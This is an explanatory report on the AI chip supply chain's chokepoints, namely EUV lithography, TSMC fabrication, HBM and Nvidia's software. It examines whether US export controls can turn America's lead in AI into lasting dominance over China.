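# Can control of the chip supply chain give one nation lasting dominance in AI?

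## What are the chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain, and what is claimed for them?

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised processors, and a few companies make nearly all of the best ones. Nvidia, in California, designs more of them than anyone else. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them, using memory from two South Korean firms and one American firm, and printing machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, along with much of the machinery and many of the components China would need to make its own. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, Washington tightened these export controls in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers, and partly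 loosened them later that year.

Some people defend the controls as a way to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, and others as a way to buy time. The most ambitious argument is that control of the supply chain can make America's present advantage in AI permanent. This argument depends on chokepoints, which are stages with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny the product to everybody else. Control of the chokepoints is supposed to deny others compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models.

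### From design software to data centre

Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, is a good chip to follow through the supply chain. Its design started as code describing what the circuit should do. Chip designers all rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software to translate such a description into standard building blocks, place them, route billions of wires between them and check the result against the factory's rules. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the design time at 12 to 24 months for recent process nodes. (A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres; smaller numbers mean denser transistors.) A 3 nm process imposes more than 25,000 design rules, and an error that forces a second attempt costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the product by six to twelve months.

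Three vendors sell most chip design software. Kundojjala and colleagues put their combined share at over 85%, while the market-research firm TrendForce, in *US Rumored to Order EDA Giants to Halt Support in China* (2025), put it at 74% for 2024. The first figure is probably higher partly because it includes Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in 2025. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a slow decline from a dominant position in the American share of chip design and design software.

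Nvidia designs its own circuits. Google designs the architecture of its TPU chips, and, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom, another American company, handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Design is the most open stage of the chain, and Huawei competes in it from China. Voronoi's chart *Ranked* places Huawei fifth among the main designers by computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, far behind the four American firms.

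Manufacturing begins with lithography, which uses light to print each layer of the circuit onto a coated silicon wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new lithography systems in 2025, including older types that don't use EUV. Factories continue to depend on ASML after buying a machine because they need it serviced and upgraded, and this work brought in a quarter of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales that year.

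Foundries are companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. TSMC's share of total foundry revenue understates its importance to AI, because that total includes cheap chips for televisions and cars, while nearly all the world's AI chips pass through TSMC. It does have rivals at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. Those devices were laptop and phone processors, and the two companies are American and South Korean, so their progress could make Nvidia less dependent on TSMC without helping Chinese buyers. China's leading foundry, SMIC, ranked third in the world by revenue in TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), but TrendForce attributes its recent growth to PCs, notebooks and the chips that support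 AI processors.

A foundry makes the processor die, a single piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data, the die would spend most of its time idle and would not be a usable AI chip. Memory makers build HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) attributes the whole HBM market to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, does not appear in the HBM figures, although its share of the overall DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

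Advanced packaging then joins the processor die to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's CoWoS process, they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon carrying thousands of short, dense connections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough of these connections. Packaging capacity was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, but memory had probably taken its place by the end of 2025.

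People use "chip" for both the bare die and the finished package, which causes confusion. An H100 package holds one processor die and has room for six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though the most common versions use five, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A single die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, puts two dies and eight stacks of memory in one package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors by October 2025, but he was counting dies, so customers had received three million packaged chips. The distinction also matters for export controls, because a country can have plenty of one part and too little of another. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea inside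 Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C.

The packaged chips go onto circuit boards, and the boards go into servers, which sit in racks in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| Stage | Main firms and country | Share of the market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys (US), Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (US arm of a German group) | 31%, 30% and 13% in 2024; over 85% together on a broader count | TrendForce; Kundojjala and colleagues |
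| Circuit design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (all US); Huawei (China) | About 66%, 22%, 5%, 5% and 3% of the compute these five shipped, Q4 2025 | Voronoi |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Epoch AI |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of all foundry revenue, Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea), Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18%, Q2 2026 (rounded) | Counterpoint Research |
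| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost all CoWoS capacity; no exact figure | Epoch AI |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (all US) | 71% of AI compute together, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

American companies dominate the two ends of this chain, but the United States depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea for the physical production in the middle. The research firm Rhodium Group stresses this dependence in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, arguing that American dominance in AI chips is really the collective strength of a bloc, and that several of the bloc's members are the sole source of something essential. This makes it harder to argue that one nation could dominate through control of the chain.

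### How to count chips that differ

Anyone who wants to regulate AI chips, or to compare two countries' stocks of them, has to put unlike chips on one scale. The US export rules use total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

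TPP of the H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 is again about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed-up, so a designer cannot double a chip's score by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

The other common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by that of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips on 8-bit operations, of which the H100 performs 1,979 trillion per second. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000 and makes it about 0.5 H100e.

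H100e can also be calculated by dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's, as Epoch AI does when it compares Huawei with Nvidia. The two methods agree for most chips, but not for Nvidia's B300. The B300 reaches 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 54,000 and an H100e of about 3.4. On 8-bit numbers it reaches only about 4,500 trillion, which gives an H100e of 2.3. Estimates of the total H100e of the same group of B300s could therefore differ by nearly half, depending on the method.

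Both units describe a chip on paper and leave out memory, networking and software. The Ascend 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but comparable memory bandwidth, so H100e understates its usefulness for work that waits mostly on memory, such as generating a model's answer piece by piece. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so leaving out software tends to make its chips look better than they are in practice. Growth on paper and growth in practice can differ widely even within a year. In a November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

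### The claim

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas sets out the reasoning behind the export controls. The strategy is meant to help the United States be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Export controls restrict China's supply of compute, while American industrial policy and foreign partnerships increase America's. Harithas writes that strategic planners expect the first country to reach AGI to "usher in the hundred-year dynasty", but he does not name the planners or argue for their expectation.

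Rhodium Group says policymakers across Washington showed hubris in coming to believe that the United States could "lock in" its advantage in chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier models, and so secure lasting technological and geopolitical dominance.

Much depends on the kind of advantage and how long it lasts. A lead is an advantage at one moment. It can be a compute gap, the ratio between the compute available to the United States and to China, or a capability lag, the time by which one country's best models trail the other's. A long lead persists for years. It could bring large benefits in export markets, in weapons, or in time to make the technology safe, but the other country eventually catches up. Lasting dominance means that one nation can impose its will on the rest and they cannot undo its position. The United States had a long lead in atomic bombs, then the most powerful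 weapon ever built. It was the only country to have them from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

A lead turns into dominance only if the leader uses the time to stop others from catching up, or if being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. Many people think AI might differ from earlier technologies because of the second possibility. AI companies already use their models to speed up work on the next ones, so a country that was ahead in this might widen its lead.

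To get from chokepoints to dominance, the argument needs all of the following.

1. The suppliers cannot be replaced. China has to fail to reproduce EUV lithography, leading-edge fabrication and HBM, and also fail to find a way around them, for as long as the strategy runs.
2. The controls reach the suppliers and hold. ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix answer to governments in The Hague, Taipei and Seoul, so American rules have to work abroad. They also have to survive smugglers, lobbyists and changes of mind in Washington.
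3. The compute gap stays wide. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The strategy needs a gap of that order to last even after China has smuggled, rented and manufactured what it can.
4. More compute gives better AI. Rhodium Group reports that American AI firms outspent Chinese ones on data centres by five to one in 2022 and 2023 and by ten to one in 2025, and that Chinese developers nevertheless narrowed the distance between their models and the American ones.
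5. Better AI gives power that others cannot undo. The others would have means of resistance that do not depend on AI. China, for one, is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials, some of which go into chipmaking equipment.

A claim that depends on many conditions can be unlikely even when each condition is likely. If, for illustration, each of these five conditions had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8^5, or about one in three.

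Export controls can still be useful if one step in the argument for lasting dominance fails. The United States could have a long lead even if better AI does not give it irreversible power. If the compute gap narrows, the controls may still have delayed that by some years. Harithas's goal is to raise the cost of competing until improvised supplies of chips no longer suffice, which is more modest than a perfect embargo. Most of the ordinary case for export controls would therefore hold even if the dominance claim were false, and the controls could succeed without showing that the claim is true.

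Harithas also doubts that the gap in total national compute is the right thing to watch, because China needs only enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up. He judges that it could already assemble clusters of about 100,000 processors, the size of the largest American training runs when he wrote. But if a single leading model needs millions of processors by 2030, as he expects on current trends, he argues that a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestically made chips would no longer be enough.

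That answer makes the strategy depend on timing. The controls should constrain China more as leading models need more chips, but Chinese firms also get more time each year to build substitutes, and the controls give them a reason to hurry. Rhodium Group already sees the response in chipmaking equipment, where China's largest toolmakers have been growing quickly in their home market while sales there by the leading foreign firms have slipped. How much that growth threatens the strategy depends on which machines the Chinese firms can make. Naura, the largest of them, makes nearly every kind of tool a chip factory needs, but not lithography machines.

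## Why are these suppliers so hard to replace?

Lithography is the part of chipmaking that a newcomer would find hardest to copy, and the difficulty begins with optics. A lithography machine projects its pattern from a reticle, a plate that carries the blueprint for one layer of the chip. However good the machine is, light of a given wavelength cannot form an image finer than a certain size. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives the formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

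CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print in one exposure, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1, which cannot go below 0.25, covers everything else chipmakers can do to sharpen the image, such as controlling how light strikes the reticle.

The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the best of them reach an NA of 1.35, which is possible only because the light passes through a layer of water just above the wafer (immersion lithography). EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33. With k1 at 0.3, the formula gives:

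DUV immersion: 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 43 nm

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists a resolution of 13 nm for the standard machine and 8 nm for the newer "High-NA" machine, which has an NA of 0.55. Process node names don't match these sizes, and chipmakers use the 13 nm machines for their 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. Refining the DUV machines cannot close the gap, because even at the physical limit for k1 they would reach only 36 nm. To print finer features with DUV, a chipmaker has to print one layer in several exposures, as SMIC does in China.

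### Inside an EUV machine

An EUV machine makes its 13.5 nm light by vaporising tin with a laser, because no lamp produces enough light at that wavelength and no laser produces it directly. As ASML describes the process, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse then vaporises it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off a burst of EUV light. World of Photonics, a trade fair, puts the plasma's temperature at 220,000 °C, about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The process repeats 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are only 1.4 mm apart, and the laser has to hit each one twice.

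Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers that together reflect the light. The mirrors are so smooth that, according to ASML, if one were the size of Germany, its tallest mountain would be 1 mm high.

The first mirror, the collector, sits close to the exploding tin and would soon be useless without protection. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains that a stream of hydrogen and oxygen turns stray tin into gas and carries it away, so a collector can last well over a year. Further mirrors direct the light to the reticle, which is also reflective, and then project a reduced image of the reticle onto the wafer. According to ASML, a moving stage keeps the wafer within a quarter of a nanometre of its target position, correcting it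 20,000 times a second.

ASML designs and assembles this machine but buys about 80% of the materials and parts, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), an in-house history, lists some of the sources. The droplet generator, sensors, stages and reticle handlers come from the United States. The laser comes from TRUMPF and the optics from ZEISS, both German companies. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source.

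Many of these parts have only one maker. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, counts 5,100 suppliers and explains that EUV parts are often too specialised for a second source to make economic sense. ASML depends entirely on Carl Zeiss SMT, a ZEISS subsidiary, for its optics. It writes that if that company stopped supplying it, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. The two have an exclusive arrangement, so a rival machine builder could not order the same mirrors and would have to develop an equivalent optics maker as well as the machine itself.

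### How long EUV took

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s and met with scepticism. The US Department of Energy then funded research at its Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, to turn the research into a product. ASML started its own programme in 1997 and began working with the Americans two years later.

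Jos Benschop, whom ASML hired to start its EUV programme, once predicted volume production for 2006. ASML shipped its first research prototypes that year and a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. The 2010 machine's light source delivered one watt. ASML needed eight more years to reach 250 watts, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour, at which point chipmakers could use EUV in volume. The first product with an EUV-made chip, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019.

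Money is probably not the main obstacle for a newcomer. ASML puts its spending on EUV research at more than €6 billion over 17 years, or about €350 million a year. That figure leaves out what the laboratories and suppliers spent. ASML also had help from three customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which agreed in 2012 to contribute to the research for five years and took stakes in the company. But even several times €6 billion would be modest next to what states now spend on chips.

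Time and experience look like larger obstacles. Japan had its own EUV programmes and two established lithography companies, Nikon and Canon, but neither sells EUV machines. ASML also tested its prototypes with the world's best chipmakers, who told it what needed fixing. A Chinese company would have to rely on domestic suppliers and on domestic customers that had never run an EUV machine in production. Meanwhile, ASML keeps improving its technology, and in April 2025 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV light source.

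A second attempt could be quicker, though. When ASML began, researchers had considered wavelengths from 4 to 40 nm, as well as printing with beams of electrons or ions, and nobody knew which approach would work. A newcomer would start out knowing that tin plasma and multilayer mirrors do. It might also not need to match ASML's 250-watt target, which came from customers who had to make a profit. A government that wanted advanced chips at almost any price could accept a much slower machine. The history of EUV therefore suggests that a copy would take many years, but not necessarily another 22.

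### TSMC's head start

An EUV machine is of little use to a chipmaker that has not learned to run it. Samsung received the 2010 pre-production machine and sold the first product made with EUV, yet it has fallen far behind TSMC in making chips for other companies, in large part because of its lower yield, the share of manufactured chips that work.

A speck of dust or a slightly misplaced line can kill a die. If such defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, then the share of dies of area A that escape them is about:

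yield = e^(−A × D)

Yield therefore falls exponentially as dies get larger, which is hard on AI chips because their dies are close to the largest a lithography machine can print. Take a die of 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the dies would be perfect. With 0.3, only 9% would be. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre would still have a yield of 74% at that higher defect rate. (These numbers are only illustrations, and real designs do somewhat better because engineers can switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest.)

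Foundries reduce defects mainly by practice. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers find the faulty ones by processing wafers, testing the dies and tracing the failures back. The more wafers a foundry processes, the sooner it finds its mistakes, and better yield then attracts customers who order more wafers. Phone chips give TSMC early practice, because their small dies are profitable even while a process is immature. By the time AI chips move to a new node, TSMC has usually made many phone chips on it. The Taiwanese journalist 蘇 (2026) reports in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* that TSMC's 2 nm process brought in its first revenue in the second quarter of 2026, as phone makers stocked up for the new iPhone, while AI processors were filling the older 5, 4 and 3 nm lines.

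SMIC is further behind TSMC. According to Epoch AI, the 3 nm process that TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep an advantage of about two to one for the rest of the decade. Huawei's newest chips also have smaller dies than their predecessors, which Epoch AI thinks is probably because SMIC's yield on large dies would be too low.

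Advanced packaging adds to TSMC's strength, but it is easier to imitate. One mistake in TSMC's CoWoS packaging process can ruin a whole package of expensive working parts. TSMC already mass-produces CoWoS packages 5.5 times the size of the largest single die and expects to offer packages 14 times the size of that die before 2029, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026).

TSMC has not had enough CoWoS packaging capacity to meet demand since 2023, and other suppliers have quickly stepped in. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that buyers have turned to the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor and to EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS. TrendForce adds Powertech, a Taiwanese company that has developed a rival to one version of CoWoS and sold most of the next year's capacity to American chip firms. TSMC also doubled its own CoWoS capacity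 three years in a row. In June 2026, investors expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Nothing comparable has happened in leading-edge fabrication. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as expecting shortages there until 2027 and perhaps longer.

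### Why only three companies make HBM

HBM makers grind their DRAM dies thin, run thousands of vertical copper connections through them, and stack eight, twelve or sixteen of them on a base die that links the stack to the processor. If each layer has a 99% chance of surviving the stacking, a twelve-layer stack has an 89% chance of working (0.99^12). At 95% per layer, the chance drops to 54% for twelve layers and 44% for sixteen. So a manufacturer that is only slightly worse at each step throws away far more of its memory. TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* forecasts that the move to sixteen layers will make both yield and overheating harder to manage.

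Few companies are in a position to enter the HBM business, because one that isn't already good at DRAM has two difficult technologies to learn. According to Counterpoint Research, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had 87% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026. The only other companies with more than 1% were China's CXMT and Taiwan's much smaller Nanya.

A new memory supplier then has to get its product certified by a chip designer. Nvidia and its competitors test each supplier's memory before they put it beside an expensive processor, and TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* identifies this certification, together with yield, as a limit on supply. Even SK Hynix, the market leader, fell behind Samsung in passing validation for HBM4, the newest generation. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) describes how SK Hynix had trouble synchronising signals in HBM4 and had to delay mass production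 until the third quarter of 2026.

Samsung's share of the HBM market recovered from 15% in the second quarter of 2025 to 33% in the same quarter of 2026. The journalist 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, attributes the recovery to two decisions. Samsung made the DRAM layers on a newer process than its rivals used, accepting that good yields would be harder to achieve at first, and it made the base die in its own 4 nm foundry. Memory makers without access to a comparable foundry, including the Chinese ones, would find the second decision hard to copy.

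Market share has changed so rapidly that no single HBM company is indispensable. Nvidia could lose any one of the three and eventually get by with the other two, but not quickly, because the DRAM makers have little spare capacity. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), cites Counterpoint's forecast that most of the large new memory factories will not open until 2028. A buyer who has lost access to all three has a harder time replacing them, because CXMT has only begun to increase its HBM production. Chinese chip designers have relied heavily on foreign stacks that they stockpiled or smuggled.

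### What protects Nvidia

Since TSMC does the manufacturing, Nvidia's position rests on software and on the systems it builds around its chips.

CUDA is the software platform that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's processors. An AI chip does thousands of small operations at the same time, and someone has to write the low-level programs that divide up the work and get the right data to the right place. CUDA includes a language for writing these programs, tools that translate the code for the chip, and large libraries of ready-made routines. Most AI researchers never use these directly, but the software they work with relies on them constantly. A developer who changes to a different chip may have to rewrite or retune a great deal of code, and doing it badly can make the chip much slower. Epoch AI notes that the choice of software for running a model can change performance more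 than tenfold on identical hardware.

Nvidia's platform improves with use. AI companies push its chips to their limits and find where the software slows them down. Nvidia fixes these problems and takes them into account when it designs the next generation of chips, which gives the companies a reason to stay.

Nvidia's other advantage is how it connects chips within a rack. Large AI models do not fit on one chip, so the chips that share a model have to exchange data constantly, and they sit idle whenever the data is late. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 of its processors inside one rack. In the Blackwell version, each processor can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, even when all 72 are sending at once. Each can send only 100 gigabytes per second outside the rack, so programmers try to keep the heaviest communication inside it. Such racks are difficult to build, and Nvidia had manufacturing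 problems with the first Blackwell ones.

Still, large customers can do without Nvidia. Google writes its own software for its TPU chips and trains its Gemini models on them. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which has the chips made, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as two million H100s and twice as much as the previous quarter's shipments. AMD sells chips that compete more directly with Nvidia's. Rewriting code to leave CUDA is hard for a small laboratory, but a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips can afford a team to do it.

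Export controls also make Chinese developers less dependent on CUDA. Those who cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have to write code for Huawei's instead, and Epoch AI thinks their work could improve Huawei's software the way American laboratories improved Nvidia's.

### Replaceable for whom?

Competition from Google and AMD does little for a Chinese buyer. TSMC also makes Google's TPUs and AMD's processors, and both need HBM from the same three companies. Asia Business Daily reported in 2025 that Samsung was practically AMD's only supplier of one kind of HBM. Washington can restrict the sale of AMD's chips as easily as Nvidia's. Samsung and Intel, as alternatives to TSMC, would also help a Chinese buyer little, because both depend on ASML. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that Intel bought the first of ASML's newest High-NA machines.

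A chokepoint can belong to a single firm or to a coalition of countries that apply the same controls. ASML has one of its own because nobody can manage without it. HBM buyers can choose among several firms, but those firms are all in South Korea or the United States, so the two countries hold that chokepoint together.

The suppliers can be put in a rough order, with the hardest to replace at the top.

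| Supplier and product | Alternatives for an American buyer | Alternatives for a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, EUV machines | None | None on the market |
| TSMC, leading-edge fabrication | Samsung and Intel, in part | SMIC, at about half the transistor density |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, HBM | Each other, if they have capacity | CXMT, in small but growing quantities |
| TSMC, advanced packaging | Intel, Amkor, SPIL, Powertech | Chinese packaging firms, unproven on the largest packages |
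| Nvidia, chip design and software | Google, AMD | Huawei |

The order of the second and third rows is debatable. In 2026, memory limits Huawei's output more than fabrication does. But Epoch AI expects China's HBM shortage to shrink quickly over the next few years, while SMIC's density disadvantage stays about the same. TSMC therefore looks harder to replace in the long run.

A coalition's chokepoint has a practical advantage for its members, because their suppliers compete with each other and an accident at one does not stop all supply. SK Hynix's trouble with HBM4 disrupted Nvidia less than it would have if Samsung had not been ready. But it is politically fragile, because it holds only if every member agrees to keep it closed. If South Korea let Samsung sell its best memory to China, an American ban on sales by Micron would make little difference. With EUV, the Dutch government can stop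 a sale by itself, though it would be hard for anyone else to stop a sale the Dutch wanted to allow.

The United States depends most on partners for the products that are hardest to replace. EUV machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, and most leading-edge fabrication takes place in Taiwan. Chip design, which the United States controls most firmly, is the easiest of the five products to replace. The United States does have some leverage over ASML, because every EUV machine contains a light source from San Diego and other American parts, and ASML confirms that it needs export licences under both American and Dutch law. How much control this gives the United States depends on how far its rules apply to foreign factories and whether the governments there cooperate.

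## How can Washington control machines and chips made in other countries?

American export rules cover many goods that never enter the United States. The Commerce Department claims authority over anything on American soil and anything of American origin, wherever it is. It also claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, which is how it can forbid a Taiwanese factory to deliver a chip to a Chinese customer.

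### Lists, licences and the foreign direct product rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, BIS has issued all the American chip controls since October 2022 as rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can therefore tighten or loosen them without a vote in Congress.

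BIS keeps two main lists. The Commerce Control List describes products by their technical properties, and includes chipmaking tools (entry 3B001) and AI chips (entry 3A090). The Entity List names companies and other organisations. An exporter may need a licence to sell a listed company something that another firm in the same city could buy without one. BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020.

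Exporters can apply for a licence under either list, so neither is a ban. Under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application on its merits. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. A "policy of denial" leaves almost no room for exceptions. How strict the lists are in practice depends a good deal on how BIS uses this discretion. According to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in 2021, BIS approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and $42 billion for SMIC's in about five months, though both companies were on the Entity List.

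Two rules extend the controls to foreign products. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product bound for China normally needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. BIS can lower that threshold, even to zero, for particular products. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to products with no American parts. It applies when the rule covers the customer or destination and the maker used either certain American software or technology, or a factory whose major equipment was made with such technology. BIS has issued several versions of this rule for different customers and destinations.

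Suppose a start-up in Shanghai with no connection to Huawei designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. The chip performs 320 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The American rules of October 2023 would apply to it as follows.

1. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 320 × 16 = 5,120. The control list covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.
2. The start-up's engineers used design software from Synopsys or Cadence, and TSMC etches and inspects the wafers with American machines. Either fact makes the chip a foreign direct product.
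3. The customer has its headquarters in China, which is a destination the rule covers. The chip is now subject to American law, though it has never been in the United States.
4. TSMC needs a licence from BIS before it can deliver the chip, and BIS presumes denial.

If Huawei designed the chip, the first step would be unnecessary, because a separate version of the rule covers almost anything made for Huawei with American technology, no matter how slow the chip is.

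TSMC obeys US export rules because it cannot run its factories without American machines, spare parts and software, and BIS could cut off all of them. But to comply, it also has to know who its chips are for. In 2024, dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, were found in Huawei's AI processors. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling foundries to presume that a large chip made on an advanced node is a restricted AI chip, unless a trusted designer or packaging company shows otherwise.

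### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks of finance and communication tend to form around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever most others already use. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

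A state can use a hub against others only if the hub is hard to avoid, the state has legal jurisdiction over it, and domestic institutions allow the state to use it that way. Farrell and Newman cite the internet as a case where some of these institutions were missing. The United States had laws and agencies for collecting data from American internet companies, but few legal means of making those companies shut foreigners out.

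One example from finance is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012, the European Union ordered it to disconnect Iranian banks. In 2018, SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again under American pressure, although European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran. Washington had this power over a Belgian organization because SWIFT depended on access to the American financial system.

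The AI chip industry clearly has hubs, and the United States has had the institutions to use them since 2018, but its jurisdiction over them is less clear. Washington has direct authority over Nvidia, the design-software companies and toolmakers such as Applied Materials. Its control over ASML and TSMC depends on the American technology in their products and factories, or on the consent of the Dutch and Taiwanese governments.

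Chips also differ from bank messages in ways that make the hubs less powerful. SWIFT handles every message between its members, whereas a chipmaker can lose track of a chip once a distributor has bought it. A bank is in trouble the same day SWIFT disconnects it, while a Chinese factory that can't buy new machines keeps the ones it has. Export controls therefore mostly limit what China can buy next, although controls on servicing also affect the machines already there, which depend on it.

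Farrell and Newman also expected the targets of such coercion to look for ways around the hub. Every use of a chokepoint therefore has a disadvantage for the state that controls it, though it may take years to appear.

### How the controls grew up to January 2025

Washington secured perhaps the most consequential control on China's chip industry by persuading the Dutch government to block the export of an EUV machine. SMIC ordered the machine from ASML in 2018. ASML needed a Dutch licence to deliver it, because EUV machines are on the list of sensitive goods that 42 countries maintain under the Wassenaar Arrangement. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch government let the licence lapse. The journalist Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, notes that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

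Washington forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei. Putting Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 had cut it off from many American suppliers, but TSMC kept making Huawei's chips in Taiwan because their American content was below the de minimis threshold for US export controls. In May 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips designed by Huawei. In August, it added chips designed by other firms if Huawei was involved in the purchase. TSMC stopped deliveries in September, losing a customer that had provided roughly 14% of its revenue the year before.

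The rules of October 2022 applied to China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips that combined a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 with fast connections to other chips. It also restricted tools for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, meaning processors at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. American citizens and residents could no longer help those factories without a licence.

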